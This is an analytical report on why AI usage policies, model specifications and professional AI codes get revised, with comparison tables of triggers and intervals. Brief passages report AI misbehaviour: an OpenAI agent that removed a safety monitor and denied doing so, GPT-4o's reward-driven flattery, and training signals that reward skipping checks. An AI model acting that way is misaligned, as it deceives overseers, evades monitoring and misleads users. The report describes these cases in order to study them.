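
Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) explains that the company revises its policy every year in response to its models' capabilities and customers' feedback. The annual schedule therefore explains the update's timing, but its content has other causes. Anthropic describes most of the changes as clarifications.

| Subject | Earlier rule | From November 12, 2026 |
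|---|---|---|
| Who reviews high-risk advice and decisions | A "qualified professional" in the field | A person with relevant training or experience, plus a license where the law requires one |
| Disclosure | Tell customers or end users that Anthropic's services helped | Tell the person affected that AI helped; no need to name Claude |
| Decisions in a person's favor | No exception to review | No review for some, such as paying an insurance claim in full |
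| Journalism | High-risk | Not high-risk |
| Machines that Claude controls | No specific rule | Human control and independent safety limits |
| Misleading sources for AI systems | General bans on fake reviews and personas | An explicit ban |
| Voter targeting | Banned | No blanket ban |
| Cruelty to models | No rule | Banned if "sustained and needless" |

The review requirement now applies to anyone who uses Claude for a high-risk recommendation about an individual, which closes the gap for employers. The reviewer must also have the authority to change the result. If a bank uses Claude to assess loan applications, a trained loan officer must consider each recommendation before the bank acts on it, rather than approve it automatically, and must be free to reject it.

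The exception for favorable decisions covers only insurance claims, health care and public benefits, so a bank can't use it to approve loans automatically. A health insurer can let Claude approve a scan that a doctor has ordered, but a person must review a refusal or a partial approval. American doctors had demanded a similar rule from insurers, as the AMA's policies show. Anthropic mentions only clarity as a reason, so any influence from the doctors' campaign is a guess.

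The rules for machines are the most clearly new part of the policy. They apply when Claude's output directly controls equipment that could hurt someone, such as a vehicle, an industrial press or a drug pump. A qualified person must be able to watch the machine and stop it at any time. If the machine loses its connection to Anthropic, it must stop or stay in a safe state. Limits on things like speed, force or dose must come from the equipment or a separate controller, not from the model.

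Suppose Claude operates a warehouse robot arm whose controller caps its speed at one meter per second. If Claude orders the arm to move at three, by mistake or because an attacker gave it false instructions, the arm still moves at one. The rules exempt household devices that can cause nothing worse than discomfort or inconvenience. Anthropic ties the rules to Claude's ability to take physical actions by itself and doesn't cite an accident, so the company seems to be responding to a new capability before it causes a disaster.

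The ban on planting misleading sources has a more familiar trigger. Chatbots often search the web before they answer, so a mattress company could set up ten fake independent review sites that all recommend its mattress. A chatbot might then report that reviewers agree. The ban still lets the company publish an honest page about its mattress and hope that chatbots quote it. *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026), a report for marketers, puts this rule first. Marketers have the most to lose from it.

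Anthropic points to its September 2026 threat report, which described state media, propaganda offices and commercial firms using Claude to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites. The company says it had already banned such activity in several scattered clauses. That's largely true of fake accounts and reviews, but its June 2024 policy didn't mention manipulating the sources that AI systems draw on.

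Rijo also reports two of the loosened rules, on journalism and on voter targeting. Goa (2026), in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects*, lists election targeting among the rules that Anthropic tightened, but the new text supports Rijo's account. Its section on elections bans deceiving and intimidating voters, but not tailoring honest messages to them. The new text took effect nine days after the US midterm elections, too late for those campaigns to benefit.

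Anthropic has relaxed its political rules twice, while OpenAI still bans political campaigning and lobbying outright. The technology alone can't explain the difference, because both companies' models can write persuasive messages. Anthropic's users complained, and Anthropic decided that it could separate deception from ordinary politics.

No law or known user complaint explains Anthropic's rule against cruelty to AI models. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* (2026), the company is examining whether AI systems could have interests that deserve moral consideration. The rule covers extreme cases and exempts ordinary frustration, dark fiction and research. Goa notes that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, and Pope Leo XIV have both rejected the idea that AI could be conscious. Even someone who agrees with them could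 see little harm in the rule, since it requires almost nothing of ordinary users.

### Why the text and the enforcement differ

Anthropic enforced some of its 2026 rules before writing them down, so the policy's dates make those changes look later than they were. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 could end abusive conversations from August 2025, 15 months before the policy banned cruelty to models. Goa adds that Anthropic has never published figures on how often this happens. The policy now also forbids services that disguise which program is connecting to Claude. *Anthropic ToS changes 2025*, a timeline for developers, reports that Anthropic began blocking tools that posed as Claude Code on January 9, 2026.

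Putting a rule in writing can matter even when enforcement stays the same. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claudes neue Usage Policy*, warns companies building on Claude that customers and their own lawyers can now hold them to the explicit wording, regardless of what Anthropic enforced before.

Other rules are hard for Anthropic to enforce. It can see the requests a clinic sends to Claude, but not whether a doctor reads the answers before a patient does. So the review requirement depends mostly on customers' honesty, although it does make clear who is responsible if something goes wrong. Anthropic has also given itself more freedom to act on incomplete information. In June 2024 it reserved the right to restrict users if it learned that they "have violated" the policy, but now it only has to suspect that they "may have violated" it.

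Filters cause the opposite problem when they block work that the rules allow. A company may hire a security expert to break into its network and find the weaknesses before a criminal does. Anthropic permits this because the network's owner has agreed to it. But the expert's requests may look just like a criminal's, so an automatic filter may block both.

Anthropic's answer is to give verified experts more access. They can apply to its Cyber Verification Program, and if they meet the criteria, Anthropic may adjust the filters for them. A Life Sciences Verification Program offers something similar to researchers in that field, whose questions about viruses or toxins could also trigger a filter. The need for such programs grows as models improve, because a model that is better at finding security flaws is more useful to both attackers and defenders. An established security firm can probably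 prove its good faith more easily than a talented hobbyist.

OpenAI's policy allows the company to exempt a particular partner from some of its rules, after considering the partner, the proposed use and the safeguards. The partner may then do something the policy forbids to others, whereas Anthropic's security expert was never breaking a rule and only needed a different filter. OpenAI may require written terms for such an exception, and the public may never see those terms.

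Companies can also restrict their models without publishing a rule. WIRED's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* describes Anthropic's plan to covertly limit how much Claude Fable 5 would help competitors develop AI models. A researcher who got poor results might have blamed the model or their own idea without suspecting a deliberate limit. After AI researchers protested, Anthropic said it would make the safeguards visible, but did not say it would remove them.

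## What prompts changes to the documents that say how a model should behave?

OpenAI and Anthropic revise their behavioral specifications mainly because their models have become more capable. Some revisions add rules for new abilities, such as working as an agent, and others remove detail that better models no longer need. Harm to distressed and teenage users also led OpenAI to write new rules in late 2025. In the best-known failure of that year, an update made ChatGPT excessively flattering. OpenAI already had a rule against flattery, but its own training had weakened that rule's effect.

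### The Model Spec from 2024 to 2026

OpenAI published the first draft of its Model Spec on May 8, 2024. OpenAI (2024) said the draft drew on documents its staff already used, research and work in progress. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that the company had not yet trained its models on the document in that form. So the first version recorded some existing practice but also set a target.

| Version | Main changes | Most likely trigger |
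|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | First draft | OpenAI's wish for public discussion |
| February 2025 | One order of authority for all rules; more emphasis on intellectual freedom | Feedback on the draft, perhaps politics |
| September 2025 | Principles for agents; a new top level of authority | The release of ChatGPT agent |
| October 2025 | Rules on delusions, mania and emotional reliance | Harm to distressed users |
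| December 2025 | Principles for users under 18 | Harm to teenagers, and perhaps a new law |
| August 2026 | Clearer rules on how models relate to teenagers; outdated guidance removed | Partly better models |
| October 2026 | Five values; new sections on context and oversight | More capable models and agents |

The core of OpenAI's Model Spec is the chain of command, which sets whose instructions a model should follow when they conflict. OpenAI's come first, then those of the developer who built the app, then the user's. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives two examples. If a user asks for help making a bomb, the model should follow a rule that no user or developer can override. If a user asks the model to roast them, the request overrides a weaker default against abuse.

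OpenAI has revised this order twice. In 2024 some rules stood outside the chain of command, but the February 2025 version brought them all into it, according to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a review of that version. In September 2025 OpenAI added a top level called root for rules that nothing in a conversation can override. Those rules previously had the same authority as system messages, which are background instructions that a model receives before the user's first message (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*).

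The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec encouraged models to discuss controversial subjects instead of avoiding them. It came out three weeks after President Trump took office, while Republicans were accusing AI companies of censorship, so some observers suspected OpenAI of trying to please the new administration. OpenAI denied this, and the 2024 draft partly supports the denial, because it already told models to take an objective point of view and not to try to change anyone's mind. Politics may still explain why the 2025 version put more emphasis on these ideas.

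The September 2025 revision has a clearer cause. When OpenAI added rules for agents, it cited ChatGPT agent, a product it had released in July that can operate a web browser for its user. Under these rules, an agent should stay within limits the user has agreed to and prefer actions it can undo.

Better models can also make a rule unnecessary. OpenAI once advised its models to show their work before answering a hard calculation. It wrote that by March 2026, models were learning to do this by themselves during training. In August, OpenAI removed guidance meant for models that don't reason before they answer.

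### Five values

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec around five values: staying faithful to what people intend, doing as little harm as possible, being honest and open, helping people decide and act for themselves, and acting with care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that its models are getting smarter and taking more consequential actions, so they need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address.

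That reason applies well to a new section on context, which covers what a model should do with memories, files and earlier conversations. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German article for IT professionals, describes two of OpenAI's examples. If a payee's bank details have changed, an agent that pays bills automatically should ask before paying. And if a user once told ChatGPT that she was pregnant, it should not reveal this in a message it drafts to her colleagues. This guidance came about 18 months after ChatGPT became able to draw on a user's past chats in April 2025.

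OpenAI also added a section on human oversight, which says a model should not evade monitoring, correction or shutdown. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, noted that a week earlier OpenAI had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. The new section closely matches that incident, but a week is very little time for staff from many departments to approve an update. But OpenAI may have known about the incident long before disclosing it, so the timing doesn't rule out a connection.

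*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the old and new wording of OpenAI's rules for agents. OpenAI moved its rule on controlling side effects from root level to user level, so a user can now explicitly waive it. It also added a root-level rule that a model must treat the side effects of its actions as real unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise, even if the task looks like a test. For example, if an agent is tidying a company's files and finds a folder that other teams might need, the user can tell it to delete the folder anyway, but the agent may not decide by itself that the folder is fake and delete it.

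OpenAI described some of its deletions as retiring style guidance, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Most of the guidance probably was about style, but OpenAI also cut most of two sections with instructions for the model to love humanity and to be curious. Mowshowitz objected that loving humanity is not a style. The objection is fair, because OpenAI's description makes a substantive change sound editorial, as do some of the "clarifications" in usage policies. Even so, Mowshowitz found the new document similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

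### How a changed sentence reaches a model

Publishing a new sentence does not change how any model behaves. OpenAI's rule about changed bank details is a convenient example of what has to happen, in outline:

1. Staff write the rule. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change, and a group drawn from departments such as research, safety, product and legal approves it.
2. They turn it into training material. This could be a set of conversations in which an agent notices new bank details on an invoice and asks the user before paying. It could also be a grading criterion that gives a low score to any agent that pays without asking.
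3. Engineers retrain the model. They start with a model that has already learned from a huge amount of text, and first train it to imitate ideal responses. Then they use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many responses and the training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's own description of this sequence.
4. They evaluate the result. They need to know whether the agent asks about changed bank details, and also whether it now pesters the user about every ordinary bill. Testers try the model, and some users may get it in a trial.
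5. OpenAI releases the model, often to some users before others.

The third step is the least predictable because the score combines several reward signals. An agent may get points for asking about bank details and also for finishing tasks quickly. If the reward for speed is too strong, the agent will learn to pay without asking, even though the written rule hasn't changed.

OpenAI can also edit the system message instead of retraining the model. In January 2026 it did this to make one of its GPT-5.2 models more conversational. Editing the message is much faster than retraining, but it works best for simple instructions about tone or tools.

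OpenAI says it usually writes the Model Spec for how its models should behave zero to three months ahead, so some passages describe what the models already do when the text is written.

### The flattery of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it praised almost anything they wrote. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model had also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update on April 28, and the withdrawal took about a day.

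The February 2025 version of the Model Spec already told models not to be sycophantic, and The Verge reported on that guidance when it came out. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that its training starts from the principles in the Model Spec and then uses signals such as users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It said that this time it had given too much weight to short-term feedback.

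In its second, more specific explanation, OpenAI said it had added a new reward signal based on those ratings, and that this weakened the main signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check" (quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*). People tend to like praise, so a model that learns from their ratings will learn to praise them.

OpenAI also had a chance to catch the problem before the release. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, nobody had told the testers to look for flattery. Some of them said the model seemed slightly off, but users in a trial liked it, and OpenAI released it.

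The model therefore broke an existing OpenAI rule, and OpenAI responded mostly by changing how it trains and tests models. OpenAI's summary of the September 2025 Model Spec doesn't mention flattery. Someone who read only the revisions could miss one of the most widely reported chatbot failures.

OpenAI wrote that people had started using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice" far more than they had a year earlier, and that this had not been a primary focus (Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy*). This lesson mattered for later versions. A model that agrees with everything is annoying when someone asks about a business plan, but it can be dangerous when they believe their neighbors are spying on them.

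### Distressed and teenage users

In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI. Reports also described users whose delusions had grown during long conversations with ChatGPT. On October 3, OpenAI retrained GPT-5 Instant, its faster model, to recognize when users were in distress and calm the conversation. It revised the Model Spec later, on October 27.

OpenAI extended the section on self-harm to cover signs of delusions and mania. In those cases, a model should acknowledge the person's feelings without endorsing a false belief. OpenAI also added a root-level section called "Respect real-world ties", which discourages language that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the model.

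The February 2025 version already had a rule covering suicide, which prohibited models from encouraging or enabling self-harm. If ChatGPT did what the parents claim, it broke that rule. OpenAI admitted in August that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, which is a failure of training.

In an amended complaint in October, the parents also blamed the wording of OpenAI's guidance, which they alleged the company had weakened over time. They cited the 2024 draft, in which OpenAI told models not to "change or quit the conversation" when users raised mental health problems. OpenAI had a defensible reason for that wording, since a chatbot that suddenly refuses to talk may leave a suicidal person feeling more alone. But the instruction could also keep the model in long conversations, where its safeguards were weakest. OpenAI has denied that ChatGPT caused the death.

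For delusions and emotional reliance, there really was a gap in the text. OpenAI's own measurements from October 2025 point the same way. It graded the retrained model and the previous GPT-5 on conversations that it had chosen because they were difficult:

| Subject | Previous GPT-5 | Retrained GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% compliant | 91% compliant |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% |
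| Delusions and mania | 27% | 92% |

The previous model did best on the one subject for which it already had an explicit rule. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because OpenAI chose the conversations and graded both models against its new standards, which included rules that nobody had written when OpenAI trained the previous model.

OpenAI was also filling a gap when it added its Under-18 Principles on December 18, 2025. The earlier text had safety rules for everyone but no comparable standard for teenagers. Under these principles, a model should refuse sexualized or violent immersive roleplay with users aged 13 to 17 and should not help them hide harmful behavior. When there is a real risk, it should encourage them to involve a parent or another trusted adult.

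OpenAI said it was codifying how it already built products for teenagers, which is believable because it had introduced parental controls in September. The lawsuit is an obvious reason for the work as a whole, but a California law on companion chatbots fits the date better. The law, which requires protections for minors, took effect on January 1, 2026, two weeks after the revision. This connection is an inference, because OpenAI's release note doesn't mention the law and it is debatable whether ChatGPT counts as a companion chatbot. In August 2026 OpenAI clarified the principles on how a model should relate to teenagers.

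### Claude's constitution

Anthropic's equivalent of the Model Spec is called Claude's constitution. The first version, from May 2023, was about 2,700 words long, according to a news story that the blogger Currier quotes. That version borrowed from the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service (*Anthropic Unveils New Constitution for Claude Emphasizing Understanding Over Rule Following*). *Why ChatGPT Acts That Way* quotes one principle, which begins "Please choose the response that is the most helpful, honest, and harmless".

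Anthropic used the principles in two stages of training. First, Claude wrote an answer, criticized it in light of a principle and rewrote it, and Anthropic trained the model on the improved answers. Then an AI model compared pairs of answers and picked the one that better fit a principle, which is why the principles were phrased as choices. Those judgments guided the reinforcement learning, for which OpenAI relied more on human ratings.

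On January 21, 2026, Anthropic replaced its earlier list with a long explanation of what it wants and why. The new document is 84 pages long and written primarily for Claude itself (Mor, Abend and colleagues, *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*), whereas OpenAI writes the Model Spec mainly for people. Anthropic still uses its text directly in training, to generate examples and rank responses, and it kept some absolute prohibitions, such as the one on helping to make biological weapons (Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*). Otherwise, the company says in *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) that it generally prefers "good values and judgment over strict rules".

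Anthropic's main stated reason for changing Claude's guidelines is that rules don't cover every situation. Claude struggled to apply its guidelines to new situations, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026). An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan (2026) that models "need to understand why we want them to behave in certain ways".

The constitution gives a second reason, about how training works. Suppose Anthropic trained Claude always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even when this isn't in the person's interest. Along with the rule, Claude might learn that it is the kind of system that protects itself before it helps anyone, and then behave that way in unrelated conversations. If this is right, a badly chosen rule can do damage far outside its subject. The worry is plausible, since models often generalize from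 training in ways that surprise the people who trained them.

No incident seems to have forced the change. Better models probably made it possible, because a model has to be fairly capable to benefit much from 84 pages of reasoning. This is an inference, but it fits what OpenAI says about dropping instructions that its newer models no longer need.

The change also began before the publication date. In late 2025 a user got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce much of a long text about its values. Amanda Askell, who leads Anthropic's work on Claude's character, confirmed that the text was based on a real document and that Anthropic had trained Claude on it. Anthropic had therefore trained at least one model on an earlier version of the text while the 2023 list was still the public one.

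OpenAI defended written rules two months after Anthropic's change. It argued that intelligence can't settle questions on which reasonable people disagree, such as how much risk a user may choose to take. If the only rule were to be helpful and safe, the model would decide the limits, and the public would have nothing specific to dispute. A company with explicit rules also has to change them explicitly. This is a strong argument for publishing rules, but it doesn't refute Anthropic's point that a model learns better from reasons than from rules.

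Observers disagree about whether the two companies have moved closer since then. 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese report based on a Reuters story, said OpenAI's five values echo Anthropic's approach. Mowshowitz thought the contrast had, if anything, widened, because OpenAI's values are still principles for action while Anthropic emphasizes character. OpenAI kept its order of authority essentially unchanged, which supports Mowshowitz's view. A model that thinks a user is making a mistake should normally say so and then let the user decide. But the two companies gave nearly the same reason for their revisions, which was that no list of instructions covers every situation.

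### Microsoft publishes first and trains later

Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models in September 2026. The draft puts human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). A model must accept being shut down, and it must fail a task rather than work around the rules to complete it. For example, an agent that needs a payroll file for a report but lacks permission to open it should say that it can't finish the report, even if it has found a colleague's password.

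Microsoft published the draft without having used it in training. It plans to revise the text and use the new version to guide development from 2027. Critics can therefore object to a sentence before any model has been trained on it, when changing it requires little more than an edit. OpenAI's 2024 draft was similar, although it also described practices that OpenAI already followed.

Microsoft probably needed a code because it had set out to build its own frontier models and had to decide how they should behave. For years it had relied mainly on OpenAI's models, and the companies' agreement restricted it from pursuing the most advanced AI independently. A new agreement in October 2025 removed that restriction, and in November Microsoft set up a team to build what it called "humanist superintelligence".

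### Older models and measured compliance

The newest text doesn't describe every model in use. OpenAI released its o3 model in April 2025. In May 2026 it announced that o3 would leave ChatGPT that August, but it did not change developers' access to o3 through its API. A developer may keep an old model because the app works and a replacement would need testing. Users of that app would then be talking to a model that OpenAI trained before it wrote its rules on agents, emotional reliance or teenagers. Anthropic's constitution applies to the company's mainline, general-purpose models, but not necessarily to specialized ones.

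Even a new model won't follow the text perfectly. OpenAI wrote in October 2026 that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec, and it had given several reasons for such gaps in March. Training may lag behind an update, and training can't cover every situation that hundreds of millions of users will create. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, and then behave differently in a new situation.

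In March 2026, OpenAI released a set of tests that covers as many statements in the Model Spec as possible, with a few examples each. It reported that compliance had improved broadly from older models to newer ones, but acknowledged that a small part of the improvement came from judging older models against policies written after their training.

Outside researchers have also tested compliance. *SpecEval* (Ahmed et al., 2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements from the companies' published specifications. The test was whether a company's models obeyed its rules as judged by another of its own models, which is a fairly modest standard. The study found compliance gaps of up to 20% between providers.

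In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for weaknesses in the documents themselves. They generated more than 300,000 requests that forced a choice between two values, such as business success and fairness, and gave them to 12 models. The models' answers differed substantially in more than 70,000 cases. On the requests where OpenAI's models disagreed most with each other, frequent violations of the company's Model Spec were 5 to 13 times as common as on other requests.

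The wording may have caused some of those violations. If a specification requires a model to assume good intentions and also to prevent harm, two models can resolve a conflict between those rules differently, with a passage to support each choice. The three AI models that graded the answers often disagreed about whether an answer broke the rules. More training can't fully solve that problem, because someone first has to decide which value takes priority and write it down.

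## Which triggers are most common across the sectors?

New AI capabilities and products are the most common trigger. They best explain 16 of the 36 changes in the table below, while incidents best explain only three. Changes of government best explain four, and pressure from customers, users or industry best explains another four. Together, these two triggers account for every change that only loosened a code. The ranking depends a lot on how much one trusts the reasons issuers give for their own revisions.

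### The revisions side by side

The table includes supplements that add requirements or cover new ground. It leaves out first versions, editorial changes, texts that only explain an existing rule, and OpenAI's nine changelog entries from before 2023, because they would outweigh the other companies' entries. Months run from the previous substantive version or, for a supplement, from the text it adds to. The FDA had no final text before 2022, so its interval starts with the 2019 draft. "Tighter" includes new demands that a professional body makes of other people. A dash marks a missing date or an unclear official reason.

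Some rows list a second trigger after a semicolon, but the evidence column and the counts cover only the first. "Stated" means that the best evidence for that trigger is the issuer's own explanation.

| Date | Document | Months | Direction | Stated trigger | Best-supported trigger | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Medicine* | | | | | | |
| Jun 2019 | AMA policy | 12 | Tighter | – | Filling in detail | Inferred |
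| Jan 2021 | English guide for suppliers | 28 | Tighter | Showing what the NHS wants | Filling in detail | Stated |
| Sep 2022 | FDA software guidance | 36 | Tighter | Automation bias | Filling in detail; industry comments | Documented |
| Jun 2023 | AMA policy | 48 | Tighter | – | Incident (denied claims); new capability | Inferred |
| Jan 2024 | WHO supplement | 31 | Tighter | Multimodal models | New capability | Stated |
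| Nov 2024 | AMA policy | 17 | Tighter | Language models | New capability; denied claims | Documented |
| Oct 2025 | WMA statement | 72 | Both | AI's rapid spread | New capability | Stated |
| Jan 2026 | FDA software guidance | 40 | Looser | Less regulation | Change of government; industry | Inferred |
| Jun 2026 | AMA policies | 19 | Tighter | Opaque models, insurers' AI | New capability; denied claims | Documented |
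| Oct 2026 | AMA supplement on agents | 4 | Tighter | AI agents | New capability | Stated |
| *Finance* | | | | | | |
| Dec 2023 | NAIC bulletin (supplement) | 40 | Tighter | – | New law; new capability | Inferred |
| Aug 2024 | HKMA supplement | 57 | Tighter | Generative AI | New capability | Stated |
| Apr 2026 | US model risk guidance | 180 | Looser | Experience, industry feedback, better models | Change of government; industry | Inferred |
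| Oct 2026 | MAS guidelines (supplement) | 95 | Tighter | Growing use and risks of AI | New capability | Stated |
| *Defense* | | | | | | |
| Jan 2023 | Directive 3000.09 | 122 | Both | Advances in technology | Scheduled review; new capability | Documented |
| Jul 2024 | NATO strategy | 33 | Tighter | Generative AI | New capability | Stated |
| Nov 2024 | Britain's JSP 936 (supplement) | 29 | Tighter | Carrying out the 2022 policy | Filling in detail | Stated |
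| Jan 2026 | Pentagon memo on "responsible AI" | 71 | Looser | Speed | Change of government | Inferred |
| Jun 2026 | NSPM-11 | 20 | Both | Earlier "bureaucracy" | Change of government; dispute with a supplier | Documented |
| *Usage policies* | | | | | | |
| Feb 2023 | OpenAI | 3 | Tighter | More specific guidance | New product | Inferred |
| Jan 2024 | OpenAI | 11 | Looser | Clarity, later national security work | Customers; new product | Stated |
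| Jun 2024 | Anthropic | – | Both | New products | New product; new law | Stated |
| Nov 2024 | Meta's exception (supplement) | – | Looser | Allied lead over China | Customers | Inferred |
| Jan 2025 | OpenAI | 12 | Tighter | "Applicable laws" | New law | Stated |
| Feb 2025 | Google's principles | 80 | Looser | Global competition | Customers | Inferred |
| Sep 2025 | Anthropic | 15 | Both | Capabilities, user feedback | New capability; user complaints | Stated |
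| Oct 2025 | OpenAI | 9 | Both | One policy for all products | Filling in detail; new law | Stated |
| Nov 2026 | Anthropic | 14 | Both | Yearly revision | Scheduled review; new capability | Stated |
| Nov 2026 | OpenAI | 13 | Tighter | Clarity | New capability | Inferred |
| *Behavioral specifications* | | | | | | |
| Feb 2025 | Model Spec | 9 | Both | Feedback on the draft | Users; perhaps politics | Stated |
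| Sep 2025 | Model Spec | 7 | Tighter | ChatGPT agent | New capability | Stated |
| Oct 2025 | Model Spec | 1 | Tighter | Users' well-being | Incident | Inferred |
| Dec 2025 | Model Spec | 2 | Tighter | Codifying existing practice | Incident; new law | Inferred |
| Jan 2026 | Claude's constitution | 32 | Both | Rules can't cover everything | New capability | Inferred |
| Aug 2026 | Model Spec | 8 | Both | Outdated guidance | New capability | Stated |
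| Oct 2026 | Model Spec | 2 | Both | More capable models | New capability | Stated |

"Filling in detail" covers changes where the issuer mostly wanted a more usable or complete text. No single outside event explains those.

| Trigger | Medicine | Finance | Defense | Usage policies | Specifications | All | Without inferred triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New capability or product | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 13 |
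| Filling in detail | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Change of government | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Customers, users or industry | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Incident | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| New law | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Scheduled review | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Protest | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 4 | 5 | 10 | 7 | 36 | 23 |

### How far to trust the counts

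When the inferred triggers are dropped, new capabilities' share rises from 44% to 57%, the incidents disappear, and only one change of government remains. Much of this shift comes from what issuers are willing to write down. A company will readily explain that its models have improved, but it is less likely to write that it wanted a defense contract or that one of its users came to harm. Of the 23 remaining triggers, 18 are supported by the issuer's own statements and five by records such as resolutions and presidential orders.

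If second causes counted equally with main causes, the number of changes attributed to pressure from customers, users or industry would double from four to eight, and the number attributed to new laws would rise from two to five. The counts also depend on which cause is treated as the main one. For example, a reader who accepts only stated reasons could move the bank guidance from the change of government row to the industry row.

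Other rows are debatable too. Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, a law firm's commentary, notes that OpenAI's October 2025 policy fits new state laws on AI in health care. California, for example, had regulated AI-generated messages to patients since January 2025. These laws are a plausible cause of the clause on licensed advice, though not of the whole revision.

The sample is small and hand-picked. OpenAI accounts for 11 of the 36 changes and the AMA for five, partly because both keep good public records. Protest has no entries because the clearest case, at Google in 2018, led to a first version rather than a revision. The sample also excludes incidents that changed nothing, so it can't show how often an incident leads to a revision.

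The intervals differ more clearly than the triggers:

| Kind of document | Intervals | Median months | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical bodies' codes (AMA, WMA, WHO) | 7 | 19 | 4–72 |
| Civilian regulators' and government guidance | 7 | 40 | 28–180 |
| Military rules | 5 | 33 | 20–122 |
| Usage policies | 8 | 12.5 | 3–80 |
| Behavioral specifications | 7 | 7 | 1–32 |

These medians make codes look shorter-lived than they are, because they include only texts that somebody eventually changed or supplemented. Singapore's FEAT principles, for instance, have never been reworded. Usage policies may also now be changing less often. The median gap between the 14 entries in OpenAI's changelog is a little over three months, but each of the last four gaps was between nine and 13 months.

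### Studies that follow every version

The most useful comparison comes from safety frameworks, in which AI developers explain how they will decide whether a model is too dangerous to train or release. Zhu collected the public versions of these frameworks from 12 developers, seven of which had at least two versions (*Silent Revision*, 2026). Zhu traced 710 commitments across 12 pairs of consecutive versions, recorded whether each had become stronger or weaker, and checked whether the developer's account of the revision mentioned the change.

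Of the commitments that changed materially between versions, 75% became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. This excludes 173 commitments that developers added. If every addition counts as a strengthening, that share falls to about 48%. Neither figure is clearly the right one, because both weight all commitments equally, and a promise to publish one more report doesn't make up for dropping a promise to test for dangerous abilities.

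Zhu also found that developers' accounts of their revisions did not properly identify 64% of material changes, including 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. Google DeepMind, for example, had defined one threshold partly by AI research going twice as fast as in 2020–2024. It removed that number while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. Under a looser standard, which only required an account to name the kind of commitment involved, developers missed 30% of material changes.

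This finding is a reason to be wary of stated triggers in general, because a developer that doesn't mention weakening a commitment can't explain why it did so. Zhu doesn't infer that developers meant to hide anything, since changelog writers may care most about what they have added. There is also reason to be cautious about the numbers, because no human apart from Zhu coded the changes independently, and the other coders were all versions of Claude, whose maker wrote some of the documents. They agreed well on whether a commitment had become weaker but less well on whether the developer had announced it.

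OpenAI's notes on its Model Spec may also become less informative. When OpenAI published an early version, it said it would post later versions on a dedicated site and would not write a blog post for every update. The full text and its history are public, so anyone can compare the wording, but they won't always learn why OpenAI changed it.

Volunteers who run open-source software projects revise their AI rules for more mundane reasons than scandals, such as repeated submissions of sloppy AI-written code. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) found that 51% of popular projects' policies for contributors who use AI had changed at least once. The most common reason was to improve quality controls (eight edits), followed by better disclosure of AI use (seven). Only three edits restricted the use of AI further. Companies that invite people to report security flaws also revise their reporting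 policies often. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) counted 205 AI-related changes to the policies of 48 AI vendors, or about four each.

Privacy policies have a much longer history, and the law looks like a stronger trigger for revising them than it does for AI codes so far. In *Privacy Policies over Time*, Amos, Acar and colleagues (2020) collected about a million policies from more than 130,000 websites, spanning over two decades. They found that policies had doubled in length and changed significantly because of the EU's data protection regulation, according to the summary in *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025). In *Privacy Policies Across the Ages*, Wagner (2022) found that policies became harder to read between 1996 and 2021, particularly around the time new privacy laws arrived.

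AI companies may well follow the same path as more AI laws take effect. But a law can prompt a revision without making it clearer. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to justify material changes to their safety frameworks. Zhu found that accounts left out 60% of material changes before that date and 67% afterward, but there were too few pairs of versions to tell whether the law made a difference.

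### What lobbying research can and can't show

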